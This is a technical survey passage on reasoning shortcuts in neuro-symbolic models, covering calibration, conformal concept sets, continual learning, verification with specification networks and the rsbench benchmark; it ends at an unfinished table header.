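The main measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0, and a model that is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The next table gives results on MNIST-Half, averaged over five runs. The last column covers digit pairs that never appeared in training.

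| Model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE | Concept ECE, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| DeepProbLog with BEARS | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Semantic Loss with BEARS | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Logic Tensor Networks with BEARS | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

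(An ECE of 0.69 is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 0.43. A fully confident model with that accuracy would score 0.57, so the two columns may count digits differently.)

BEARS roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on concepts without reducing label accuracy. Label calibration got a little worse for DeepProbLog, whose label ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.09. The remaining concept ECE is also substantial, since an equal mixture of the three readings would have an ECE close to zero. Its confidence on each ambiguous digit would be one third and, with ties broken at random, it would be right a third of the time.

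Four general-purpose calibration methods improved concept calibration much less, and their lowest concept ECE on the training pairs was 0.55. Dropout at test time and the Laplace approximation vary a single trained network, and small variations tend to stay within the same shortcut. Deep ensembles train several networks but have no term that makes them disagree about concepts.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's concept ECE from 0.81 to 0.25 and raised its label accuracy from 0.71 to 0.93. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog alone predicted actions with an F1 of 72% from concepts with an F1 of only 34%, and its concept ECE was 0.84. BEARS lowered this to 0.58. For the concepts that decide between going forward and stopping, the error fell from 0.75 to 0.14, and for those behind left turns from 0.59 to 0.02. (The separate group figures are all too low to average 0.58, so the overall figure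 must come from a different calculation.)

### Choosing which concepts to annotate

An engineer can also use a model's uncertainty to find where a few annotations would help most. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a puzzle based on Kandinsky Patterns, a set of synthetic images of simple shapes. Each example has three images of three objects each, and every object is a red, blue or yellow square, circle or triangle. The model must predict whether the third image continues a pattern that the first two share, such as "all objects have the same colour".

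The rules only compare objects with each other, so any renaming of the colours or the shapes preserves the labels. So does exchanging colour with shape. This gives 3! × 3! × 2 = 72 one-to-one readings, of which one is correct.

The model started with annotations for ten red squares, which left eight of these readings possible. An eleventh red square would have ruled out none of them, whereas a blue circle and a red circle together would have left only the correct one. In each round, the researchers requested the shape and colour of the ten objects with the highest entropy.

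With BEARS, DeepProbLog reached a concept accuracy above 90% after 50 queries. Without BEARS, selecting by entropy did no better than selecting at random, and both levelled off at around 75%. This is probably because a model that is confident about every object has nearly the same entropy for all of them, so entropy gives little basis for choosing between them.

### Two bits that a model treats as independent

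A simpler plan would be to train one ordinary model to be uncertain, but this fails for two-bit parity if the model treats the bits as independent. On an image with odd parity, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that it gives to a 1 in the first and second position. The correct parity then has probability

$$P(\text{odd}) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

As the mixtures of parity shortcuts showed, equal belief in (0,1) and (1,0) gives the correct parity a probability of only 0.5. The loss is then ln 2, about 0.69, whereas choosing either vector with certainty gives a loss of 0.

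Training also moves the model away from this point. Along the line $q = 1 - p$, the formula becomes $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$, 0.82 at $p = 0.9$ and 1 at either end. The slope is zero at $p = 0.5$, but any small difference between the bits grows until the model settles on (0,1) or (1,0). BEARS avoids the problem because it averages several models, and the average need not treat the bits as independent even if each model does. One member can predict (0,1) and another (1,0), and neither gives any probability to an even vector.

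van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, generalise this with *implicants*. An implicant is a partial list of concept values that guarantees a rule whatever the other concepts are. They prove that a model with independent concepts is optimal on an input if and only if the concepts it is certain about form an implicant.

A red light alone is an implicant of "stop", so the driving model could stay uncertain about the pedestrian. It can't be uncertain about both, because assigning each a probability of 0.5 gives "stop" a probability of only 0.75. For parity, only an assignment of values to all the bits is an implicant.

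The same analysis partly explains why training is difficult. If a model could represent every joint distribution over concepts, the loss would be convex in those probabilities, and all optima would form one connected region. If the model treats concepts as independent, the optima can be isolated points, as in digit addition, where changing one digit always changes the sum.

### When independence is enough

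If an image fully determines its concepts, the correct answer is certain, and a model that treats the concepts as independent can represent it. If a parked van hides part of a crossing, the image no longer fully determines the concepts, which may then be uncertain and dependent on each other. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken et al., 2025) covers both cases and points out that a model that can represent the true concepts won't necessarily learn them in training.

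They also proposed a loss that trains the model to assign equal probability to every member of the *confusion set*, the concept vectors that label-preserving remappings can substitute for the true one. The loss works only if the model can represent that distribution. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, tried it on a parity task with a network that read two digit images separately and predicted whether each digit was odd. Every prediction converged to 0.5, and label accuracy fell to chance (50.1%). A theorem in the 2025 paper predicts this result.

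In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) defend the independence assumption. They argue that van Krieken and colleagues used a truncated Semantic Loss, which covers only examples that satisfy the rule, while the original also covers examples that violate it. In their experiment, two digit images represented a red and a green light (1 for on, 0 for off), and the label recorded whether at most one light was on. With the full loss and a separate network for each light, they found no bias towards being certain of an arbitrary answer.

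One experiment used a single network that output a probability for each of the four combinations. On valid inputs, the network came to favour one of the three permitted combinations, regardless of what the images showed. This matches an earlier theorem by Zombori and colleagues that each training step widens any gap in probability between two acceptable outputs. Outputting joint probabilities is therefore not enough to keep a model uncertain.

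However, the traffic-light experiment doesn't test what happens when the labels don't determine the concepts. A violation occurs only when both lights are on, so each network learns from violations to recognise an "on" light. From valid pairs with one light on, the other light's network then learns to recognise "off". The data contain all four combinations, so the labels determine the concepts and a confident model is correct.

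Parity is a better test because both labels occur in training, so a lack of violations can't explain why a model learns the flipped reading. Flipping both bits still preserves the labels. In the parity task of Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, the ordinary model learned the flipped reading in 11 of 20 runs, with an average confidence of 0.98.

Part of the dispute is about what "independence" means. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that DeepProbLog starts from independent random choices, but its rules can derive dependent concepts from them. For two bits, a program could choose the first bit $b$ and the parity $u$ independently, then set the second bit to $b \oplus u$. If $b$ is 1 with probability 0.5 and $u$ is always 1, the program would give (0,1) and (1,0) probability 0.5 each. The negative results apply to models in which a network predicts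 each concept independently, as most of the systems in these experiments do.

### Revealing concepts in steps

*Neurosymbolic diffusion models*, which van Krieken and colleagues introduced in 2025, can represent dependencies between concepts without an ensemble. According to Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, such a model starts with every concept masked and reveals a subset at a time. On an image with odd parity, it could draw the first bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, then predict the opposite value for the second bit. This puts half the probability on (0,1), half on (1,0), and none on the even vectors.

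The training objective includes an *output loss* on the label that K derives from the concepts. Summing over all concept vectors can be infeasible, so the official implementation estimates this loss from samples. It uses REINFORCE leave-one-out, which compares each sampled vector's score with the average score of the others and makes the better vectors more probable.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf reimplemented the diffusion model for their parity task and computed the expectation exactly. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), it reached an average ECE of 0.060 on the bits and a label accuracy of 93.6%. Two of the 20 runs never learned parity, and 12 runs failed when trained for only 5 epochs. These figures come from researchers with a competing method, although they searched 21 settings on each task to find a good one for the diffusion model.

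### Deriving the uniform distribution from symmetry

Their own method derives the uncertainty directly from K. All the one-to-one renamings of concept vectors that leave every label unchanged form a *group*, G, because applying one after another gives another such renaming and each can be undone. The vectors that these renamings can turn into one another form an *orbit*, which Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf identify with the confusion set.

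If the labels give no reason to prefer one name over another, the probabilities should stay the same under every renaming in G. Since some renaming connects any two vectors in an orbit, all of them must have equal probability. The uniform distribution is therefore the only one that meets this requirement. Averaging a trained model's predictions over the group produces it. Each vector $c$ then receives the mean probability of all the vectors in its orbit, $O(c)$:

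$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|O(c)|} \sum_{c' \in O(c)} p_\theta(c' \mid x).$$

In one experiment, each image showed a single digit from 0 to 5, and the label had three values: one for 0, one for 1 and 2, and one for 3, 4 and 5. The group contains 1! × 2! × 3! = 12 renamings, which only exchange digits with the same label. If the network reads a 4 as a 3 with certainty, averaging over the renamings gives 3, 4 and 5 a probability of one third each without changing the predicted label. No other digit shares 0's label, so the model stays confident about 0.

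| Method | Networks | Training epochs | Label accuracy | ECE on digit 0 | ECE on digits 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 4 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.588 |
| Averaging over the group | 1 | 4 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Loss with a uniform target | 1 | 4 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 4 | 0.993 | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| Diffusion model, longer training | 1 | 40 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
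| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.102 |

Averaging has an advantage in this comparison because it receives the exact group, whereas BEARS and the diffusion model use K only through the label loss. A stronger diversity setting for BEARS reduced label accuracy to 0.678 and still gave an ECE of 0.185 on the ambiguous digits.

If every renaming in G preserves the label on every input, the method guarantees unchanged label predictions and equal probabilities within each orbit. If G is too small, the model stays overconfident about some ambiguous concepts. If G is too large, label accuracy falls. For example, treating 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2 lowered label accuracy to 0.835, while the ECE on the ambiguous digits stayed at 0.009. Engineers can therefore check G by measuring label accuracy on validation data, but not by measuring calibration.

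The restriction to one-to-one renamings excludes shortcuts that map different digits to the same digit. In MNIST-Half, the first shortcut maps both 2 and 4 to 3, and the second maps both 1 and 3 to 1. Neither is one-to-one, so the group of digit renamings contains only the identity. Averaging over it would leave an overconfident model unchanged, whereas BEARS can use both shortcuts.

### Sets of concepts with a coverage guarantee

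A model can output a set of candidate answers instead of a probability. *Conformal prediction* builds these sets to contain the true answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It takes the probability the model assigned to each correct answer in a calibration dataset and sets a threshold that 90% of them meet. For a new input, it keeps every candidate whose probability meets that threshold.

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) introduces COCOCO, a method that builds one set of labels and one of concept vectors. It then uses K to remove each concept vector that doesn't lead to a label in the label set, and each label that no remaining concept vector supports. For example, if the only label left is 10, COCOCO removes the pair (4,7). One pass produces the largest pair of subsets that are consistent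 with each other.

Let α be the permitted error rate for the original label set and β the rate for the concept set. If K is correct and complete, each revised set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α − β, which is 80% when both rates are 10%. The guarantee is an average over inputs, so it may not hold for a particular image or a rare kind of image. It also requires calibration data that have concept annotations and are *exchangeable* with new inputs, which roughly means drawn from the same source. If K is incomplete, the bound weakens. In an image dataset where two pairs of classes had identical concepts, the guaranteed label coverage fell to 62%, although the measured coverage was 89%.

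On MNIST-EvenOdd with DeepProbLog, the concept sets before revision contained all 100 digit pairs. The model was so confident in wrong digits that only an extremely loose threshold could include the correct ones. COCOCO reduced the sets to 12.1 pairs on average, with 90% coverage.

Since the original sets excluded nothing, the revised ones contain every pair that adds up to a permitted sum. The label sets contain 1.55 sums on average, and each sum in this dataset has about eight ordered pairs, so the revised sets contain roughly 12 pairs on average. The guarantee holds, but all the information about the digits comes from the predicted sum and arithmetic.

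### Whether a warning is enough

One objection is that awareness exposes wrong concepts without correcting them. The MNIST-Half results support this, since concept accuracy was 0.43 with and without BEARS. Averaging over a group of models can even discard correct concepts. In the parity experiment, 45% of the ordinary models had learned the correct bits, but averaging turned these into probabilities of 0.5.

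But the labels fit those models and the ones with flipped bits equally well, so learning better concepts requires additional information. A model's uncertainty can help obtain it. In the Kandinsky experiment, BEARS used uncertainty to choose which objects to annotate, and those annotations raised concept accuracy above 90%.

A more serious problem is that the ensemble will be confidently wrong about a concept if all its models happen to make the same mistake. For BDD-OIA, BEARS used 20 models, while the number of label-preserving maps has hundreds of digits. Low uncertainty from a small ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a concept is correct.

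Good calibration isn't sufficient evidence that a model has learned the task either. The parity model that gave every bit a probability of 0.5 had not learned it, but its ECE was 0.016, almost the same as the 0.013 from averaging over the group.

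## Reusing wrong concepts in new tasks

Marconato and colleagues show how a shortcut that did no harm in training can become dangerous in a new task. In their scenario, a self-driving ambulance uses the same concept extractor as the self-driving car, plus a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, when it stops if and only if there is a pedestrian.

Suppose the extractor is the merging model, which outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians and never outputs "pedestrian". The camera shows a pedestrian and no red light, so the model predicts a red light and no pedestrian. Under the car's rule, a red light means "stop", which is the correct decision. Under the emergency rule, the red light doesn't count and the model predicts no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. The extractor's output is the same in both cases, and the inference layer applies both rules correctly.

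| True pedestrian | True red light | Correct label in an emergency | Swapping model | Merging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | go | go | go |
| no | yes | go | stop | go |
| yes | no | stop | go | go |
| yes | yes | stop | stop | go |

In an emergency only the pedestrian matters, so a model's label accuracy drops to its accuracy on the pedestrian concept. On the invented test set from earlier, this is 50% for the swapping model and 70% for the merging model. Despite its higher accuracy, the merging model drives on in all 30 images that contain a pedestrian, while the swapping model does so in 20.

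### Which shortcuts survive a change

A deterministic shortcut α goes unnoticed in training because β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination $g$ in the support. An engineer can predict whether α will still give correct labels in a new task by repeating this check with the new task's combinations and rules. The next table shows this check for the driving task with an unrestricted extractor.

| Change | Example | Shortcuts before | Of these, still correct on labels |
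|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations, same rules | Training had no image with both a pedestrian and a red light | 35 | 26 |
| New rules, same concepts | The emergency rule | 26 | 3 |
| New concept | Stop signs, which also mean "stop" | 26 | 26 |

New combinations expose only the shortcuts that relied on a gap in the training data. Here, those are the nine of the 35 shortcuts that classify a scene with both a pedestrian and a red light as empty. The other 26, including the swapping and merging models, are not exposed.

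A new rule exposes shortcuts that confuse concepts which the rule treats differently. Multi-task learning relies on the same check during training, when the model can still correct its concepts. The three shortcuts that still give correct answers under the emergency rule only confuse "pedestrian alone" with "pedestrian and red light", which neither rule distinguishes. In MNIST-AddMul, the wrong reading that fits all three sums takes 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. A model that reuses this reading for multiplication gets 0 × 1 right but computes 0 × 2 as 1 and 1 × 3 as 0. Marconato and colleagues likewise report that shortcut concepts from addition fail at multiplication with the same digits.

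Adding a concept in this example doesn't expose any of the old shortcuts, and it raises the number of shortcuts from 26 to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542, because seven of the eight concept combinations now mean "stop". In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a model that already confuses pedestrians with red lights learns to treat stop signs as red lights too after further training on images that contain them. A model whose old concepts are correct can also lose them when new ones are added, as happened in the experiments below.

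### Three sequences of tasks

In *continual learning*, a model trains on several tasks in turn and can store only a few examples from the earlier ones. Neural networks trained this way tend to forget what they learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A common remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored examples into the new training data. Experience replay (ER) stores images with their labels, dark experience replay (DER) stores images with the scores the old model gave each label, and DER++ stores images with both.

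In their 2023 continual learning study, Marconato and colleagues tested these methods on three sequences of neuro-symbolic tasks. The first, MNAdd-Seq, has nine digit-addition tasks, with sums of 0 and 1 in the first task, 2 and 3 in the second, and so on up to 16 and 17. Each new digit first appears in a sum with 0, such as 0 + 4 = 4, so the labels determine every digit and there are no shortcuts if one classifier reads each image separately.

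Models still forgot a lot. When tested on all nine tasks after the last one, DeepProbLog without replay got 6.9% of the sums right, because small digits no longer occur in the later tasks. With DER it reached 68.3%. A purely neural model, which had to learn addition instead of receiving it as K, reached 18.6% with DER, even though it had concept annotations for 10% of the examples and DeepProbLog had none. Training on later tasks can overwrite the neural model's layer for computing the sum, but not DeepProbLog's fixed rules. So prior knowledge protects a model well against forgetting as long as the labels determine the concepts.

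MNAdd-Shortcut has two tasks. The first contains the even pairs of MNIST-EvenOdd (0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8), which allow six readings of the even digits. The second contains all pairs of odd digits, including equal ones, which allow only one reading of the odd digits. A model may learn the even digits correctly in the first task and unlearn them in the second. Handwritten 4s look like 9s, so a network learning to recognise 9s may start to read 4s as 9s. When 4 + 6 = 10 is replayed, the network can satisfy it by reading the 6 as a 1. The remaining sums then force the other even digits into the swap from MNIST-EvenOdd. The model again predicts every label correctly, and the replayed examples have helped to complete the shortcut.

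Marconato and colleagues often found exactly this reading in models that used label replay. It raises 0, 2 and 4 by 5 and lowers 6 and 8 by 5, so any sum of an even and an odd digit is wrong by 5. Among the new pairs of even digits, it gives the correct sum only for 0 + 8 and 2 + 6. If all new pairs are equally common, the shortcut should get about 6% of them right. It should read half of the digits in the two training tasks correctly.

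In the last sequence, CLE4EVR, each computer-generated image shows two objects, and its label indicates whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Each of the five tasks introduces two new colours and two new shapes. For example, the objects are red and grey in the first task and green and blue in the second. A model that classifies green as grey and blue as red predicts every label correctly in both tasks, because no training image combines colours from different tasks. But it wrongly predicts "same colour" when an image shows a red object and a blue one.

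The test on new combinations pairs objects from different tasks, and the correct answer is always "neither". Suppose a model uses only two names for all ten colours and two for all ten shapes. The objects in a pair then get different colour names half the time and different shape names half the time, so we would expect the model to answer "neither" in about 25% of cases.

### Rehearsing concepts as well as labels

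Marconato and colleagues propose a method called COOL, for concept-level continual learning. In each task, people annotate the concepts in a small share of the examples, and an extra loss term trains the extractor on these annotations. COOL also keeps a random sample of examples in a buffer. For each one it stores the image $x$, the label $y$ and the concept probabilities $\tilde q$ that the model predicted before the next task began. During the next task, it draws a batch $\mathcal{M}$ from the buffer and adds the following to the loss:

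$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(x, \tilde q, y) \in \mathcal{M}} \Big[\, a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(C \mid x)\,\big\|\,\tilde q\big) \;-\; b\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x; K) \Big]$$

The first term, *concept rehearsal*, penalises the model for changing the concepts it predicts for an old image. If it previously classified an image as a 4 and now classifies it as a 9, the penalty is large even if the sum is still correct. The second term is ordinary label replay, using the rules of the task the example came from. The weights $a$ and $b$ are tuned on validation data.

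A theorem in the study justifies this. A label's probability comes from adding up concept probabilities, so small changes in the concept probabilities can't change it much. The average loss over all tasks therefore stays low if the old model did well on the old tasks, the new model does well on the new one, and the concept predictions on old images change little. The bound holds for any rules, but its constant can be large if either model gives some correct label a very low probability.

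The theorem covers only old and current tasks, not future ones, and it also applies to a model that preserves wrong concepts. The annotations should make the concepts correct in the first place. The next table gives the results for DeepProbLog in percent, with label and concept accuracy measured on all tasks after training on the last one.

| Method | Annotated examples | Digits: labels | Digits: concepts | Digits: new pairs | Objects: labels | Objects: concepts | Objects: new pairs |
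|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1% | 57.5 | 49.2 | 12.9 | 43.5 | 19.9 | 27.9 |
| ER | 1% | 70.0 | 48.9 | 7.6 | 72.8 | 20.5 | 28.8 |
| DER | 1% | 76.2 | 49.3 | 7.3 | 73.3 | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| DER++ | 1% | 76.8 | 49.0 | 5.9 | 83.0 | 20.9 | 32.4 |
| COOL | none | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| COOL | 1% | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| COOL | 10% | 70.7 | 80.2 | 57.1 | 85.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 |

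The replay methods come close to the predictions. They classify about half of the digits correctly and get 6% to 8% of the new pairs right. For the objects, their concept accuracy is about 20%, which is what a model would score if it recognised only the two colours and two shapes from the last of the five tasks. More annotations didn't help. With 10% of the examples annotated, DER still got only 6.8% of the new digit pairs right, because it learned the current task's concepts from the annotations but nothing preserved those of the previous task.

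COOL needed few annotations. According to the study, 1% is about 30 examples per task for the digits and 12 for the objects. Without any annotations, COOL did no better on new pairs than the replay methods.

Label accuracy would have been a poor guide to choosing a method. On the digit tasks, DER++ beat COOL on labels by about nine points and got almost none of the new pairs right. On the object tasks, DER++ without annotations had a label accuracy of 85.5%, about the same as COOL with 10% annotations, but it got 23.2% of the new pairs right, against 91.9%. (The object test is easier to pass than it looks, since a model that always answered "neither" would score 100%. COOL's accuracy on the ordinary labels and concepts rules this out as an explanation.)

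These experiments kept the same rules from task to task, so they test new combinations and new concepts but not a new rule like the ambulance's. The benchmark suite rsbench includes further tests on data unlike the training set.

### A proof about pedestrians

Engineers can also reuse learned concepts to verify another network. *Formal verification* proves that a network has some property on every possible input, including those that no test set covers. The property has to be a formula, and nobody can write one that describes every possible stop sign in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore let a second neural network, the *specification network*, stand in for the description. If $f$ is the network that controls the car and $g$ detects stop signs, the property becomes

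$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate} \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

The verifier translates both networks into equations, with one variable for each neuron's output, and adds the negation of the property. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all of these constraints. Any solution describes an image on which $g$ reports a stop sign and $f$ doesn't slow down. If there is no solution, the property holds.

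The proof is about $g$, so it applies to real stop signs only as far as $g$ detects them. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the car stops for every pedestrian and uses the "pedestrian" output of a driving model as $g$. With the swapping model, the engineer would instead be proving that the car stops for every red light. The merging model never outputs "pedestrian", so every controller would satisfy the property, including one that never brakes.

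The proof is just as uninformative if the car's own concept extractor supplies both the concept and the decision. K already includes the rule that a predicted pedestrian leads to "stop", so the property holds whatever the extractor has learned, and the verifier has only confirmed the engineers' own rule.

To avoid shared errors, Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on a different dataset, preferably with a different architecture. This helps against errors specific to one dataset, but it doesn't rule out a reasoning shortcut if the specification network also learns from stop and go labels. A specification network needs direct annotations of the concept, or some other check on what it detects.

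In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the specification networks learned directly to detect a class of image, so shortcuts were not at issue. The verifier proved that small traffic-sign classifiers always agreed with these detectors. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks for safety-critical uses. This would save work, but a wrong concept in a reference network would affect every system verified with it.

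### Predicting how drugs work

None of these results come from a deployed system. The ambulance example is a thought experiment, the continual learning study used handwritten digits and rendered objects, and the verified networks had at most a few dozen neurons per hidden layer. Marconato and colleagues write that shortcuts occur in many benchmarks but that it is hard to gauge how often they occur in real applications. The closest case to an application outside vision is also a research study, although it used real laboratory data.

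*MARS* (DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues, 2024) predicts which biological processes a drug affects. Its data form a *knowledge graph*, a network of 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 processes linked by known relations. A neural network learns to follow these links from a drug to a process in at most four steps. It gets a reward for reaching a correct process, and a bonus if its path follows one of six rules that describe plausible mechanisms. In one rule, the drug activates a protein, which interacts with a second protein that takes part in the process.

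Most successful paths ignored these rules. They typically went from the drug to a process it was known to affect, then to another drug that affects the same process, and then to a second process affected by that other drug. Such a path can lead to a correct prediction, but it doesn't explain how the drug works. It also requires the drug to have known effects, which a new compound may lack. When DeLong and colleagues removed the backward edges that these paths need, the models' performance collapsed.

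They suspected that the network avoided the proteins because protein interactions make up about 90% of the edges, and a walk among them easily gets lost. To test this, they shuffled the edges while keeping the number of edges at each node the same. Performance hardly changed, so the predictions depended largely on how many edges each node had, and little on which proteins interact. They then cut the protein interactions from 86,786 to 10,000. On this smaller graph, shuffling reduced performance sharply, and MARS found the correct mechanism for all 33 test pairs whose mechanism was known.

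The most common path in an earlier system, PoLo, matched one of its rules, and its developers took this as evidence that the rules guided it. When DeLong and colleagues trained PoLo again without that rule, it performed as well as before, and the same path was still the most common.

In this case, unlike the others, the concepts have the right meanings because the names of the drugs and proteins are given, but the network reaches the right answer by an unintended route. This is closer to the question-answering models that skip an inference. The error is also harder to establish than when a model reads a 2 as a 3. DeLong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether every path through a similar drug is a shortcut.

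## Measuring concept quality apart from label accuracy

Researchers need data with annotated concepts to measure the quality of a model's concepts, and to study shortcuts they also need tasks known to have them. Few datasets offered both. Some had concept annotations but no logical rules, and reasoning benchmarks did not account for shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench to fill this gap. It combines datasets, code for scoring concepts, and a program that counts a task's shortcuts before training.

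### Digits, shapes and traffic

| Task | Input | Label | What users can configure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNMath | Handwritten digits | Results of a system of equations | Equations, digits, operations |
| MNAdd-Half, MNAdd-EvenOdd | Two handwritten digits in restricted pairs | Their sum | Nothing, the data are fixed |
| MNLogic | Handwritten 0s and 1s | Whether the bits satisfy a formula | Number of bits, the formula |
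| Kand-Logic | Images of coloured shapes | Whether the images share a pattern | Images, shapes per image, the pattern |
| CLE4EVR | Rendered 3D objects | Whether two objects share both colour and shape | Number of objects, the rule, whether objects may hide each other |
| BDD-OIA | Real dashcam images | Which of forward, stop, left and right are safe | Nothing, the data are fixed |
| SDD-OIA | Rendered traffic scenes | The same four actions | Labels, concepts and images |

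The second row contains the datasets called MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd above. MNMath extends them to several equations at once. If the only training system were 2·2 + 2 = 6 and 3 + 4 = 7, a model could read 3s as 4s and 4s as 3s, and then answer 5 when asked for 2 + 4. MNLogic can generate random formulas, so researchers can check how common shortcuts are across many rules instead of a few chosen ones.

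Bortolotti and colleagues also mark Kand-Logic, CLE4EVR and both driving tasks, but not MNLogic, as having shortcuts by default even if the training data cover every combination of concepts. But MNLogic can have them too, because its default formula is parity, which has a shortcut for any even number of bits.

SDD-OIA is useful because researchers can't rearrange real dashcam data at will. Its generator picks a label, then concepts that lead to that label, and then renders a matching scene, so researchers control which combinations a model sees. According to the *rsbench* project page, the ready-made version has 6,820 training scenes and a separate test set of 1,000 scenes in which vehicles may cross red lights in an emergency. With this test set, researchers can measure what the ambulance thought experiment describes, at least in rendered traffic.

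### Models with and without rules

The suite evaluates two neuro-symbolic predictors, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, and three kinds of model that have no K. A *concept bottleneck model* predicts named concepts and then computes the label from them with a learned linear layer. A plain neural network predicts the label directly from the image. The third is a neural network that takes its input from CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on images and their captions.

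Plain networks have no concept outputs to score, so rsbench uses TCAV to look for concepts in their internal activations. TCAV trains a linear classifier to distinguish, for example, activations for images with a pedestrian from those for images without one.

The concept scores of these families aren't directly comparable. A concept bottleneck model needs some concept annotations during training, TCAV needs them after training, and a neuro-symbolic predictor usually trains without any. If a bottleneck model recognises more pedestrians than DeepProbLog, the annotations may be the reason. A good TCAV score also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, since the activations can contain information about pedestrians that doesn't affect the decision to stop. Strictly speaking, a plain network can't have a reasoning shortcut, because it has no K to satisfy.

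Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from their evaluation that obtaining high-quality concepts is "a far-from-solved problem" for both purely neural and neuro-symbolic models, so removing the rules does not solve it. There is also little reason to expect pretrained features to solve it. CLIP may represent pedestrians and red lights quite differently, but a layer trained on "stop" and "go" labels can still combine them into one signal, since both mean "stop".

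### Confusion matrices over concept vectors

Concept accuracy and F1 score one concept at a time. A *confusion matrix* over whole concept vectors has a row for each true combination and a column for each predicted one, and its cells count images. On the invented test set of 100 road images, the merging model, which outputs "red light" for either concept, produces this matrix:

| True | Predicted: neither | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Both |
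|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The swapping model produces this one:

| True | Predicted: neither | Red light only | Pedestrian only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

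In a confusion matrix for the pedestrian concept alone, the swapping model would look like a poor detector that finds 10 of 30 pedestrians and raises 30 false alarms. The full matrix shows that the model separates all four situations perfectly but swaps two names.

*Concept collapse* summarises one aspect of the matrix, namely how many of the concept vectors the model ever predicts. If the matrix $C$ has $m$ rows and $m$ columns,

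$$\mathrm{Cls} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}, \qquad p = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{\exists i : C_{ij} > 0\},$$

where $p$ is the number of columns that contain anything other than zeros. The merging model uses two of the four columns, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The swapping model uses all four, so its collapse is 0, the same as for a correct model. Yet it gets only 50 of the 100 vectors right, while the merging model gets 70.

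Marconato and colleagues also describe a model that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0, an error the collapse score cannot detect. The score still helps in choosing a remedy. Reconstruction and entropy terms discourage merged concepts, so they are worth trying when collapse is high. If collapse is zero but the concepts are still wrong, the engineer probably needs annotations or a second task.

Collapse is also fragile, because a column counts as used even if it holds only one image. If the merging model made two random mistakes, predicting "pedestrian only" once and "both" once, its collapse would drop from 0.5 to 0. Ignoring columns that hold less than some small share of the images would help prevent this.

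With many concepts, the matrix becomes too large for the test set. BDD-OIA has 21 binary concepts, which give about 2.1 million possible vectors, but only 4,572 test images. Even a perfect model would score about 0.998 or higher if $m$ included every possible vector, so $m$ must include only those that occur. Accuracy over whole vectors also tends to fall as the number of concepts grows. A model that gets each of 21 concepts right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole vector right only 34% of the time.

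All these scores assume that the model and the annotators use the same list of concepts, an assumption Bortolotti and colleagues also make in their 2025 study of identifiability. When a model learns its rules as well as its concepts, the concept names are arbitrary, and someone has to match them to the true concepts before scoring.

### What the scores look like side by side

MNAdd-EvenOdd is small enough to work out every score for a given reading. The next table lists the scores for the correct reading and four wrong ones, all of which fit the training sums. "New pairs" are the 84 ordered pairs missing from training, weighted equally, and collapse is calculated over the ten digits.

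| Reading | Sums, training pairs | Digits | Collapse | Sums, new pairs |
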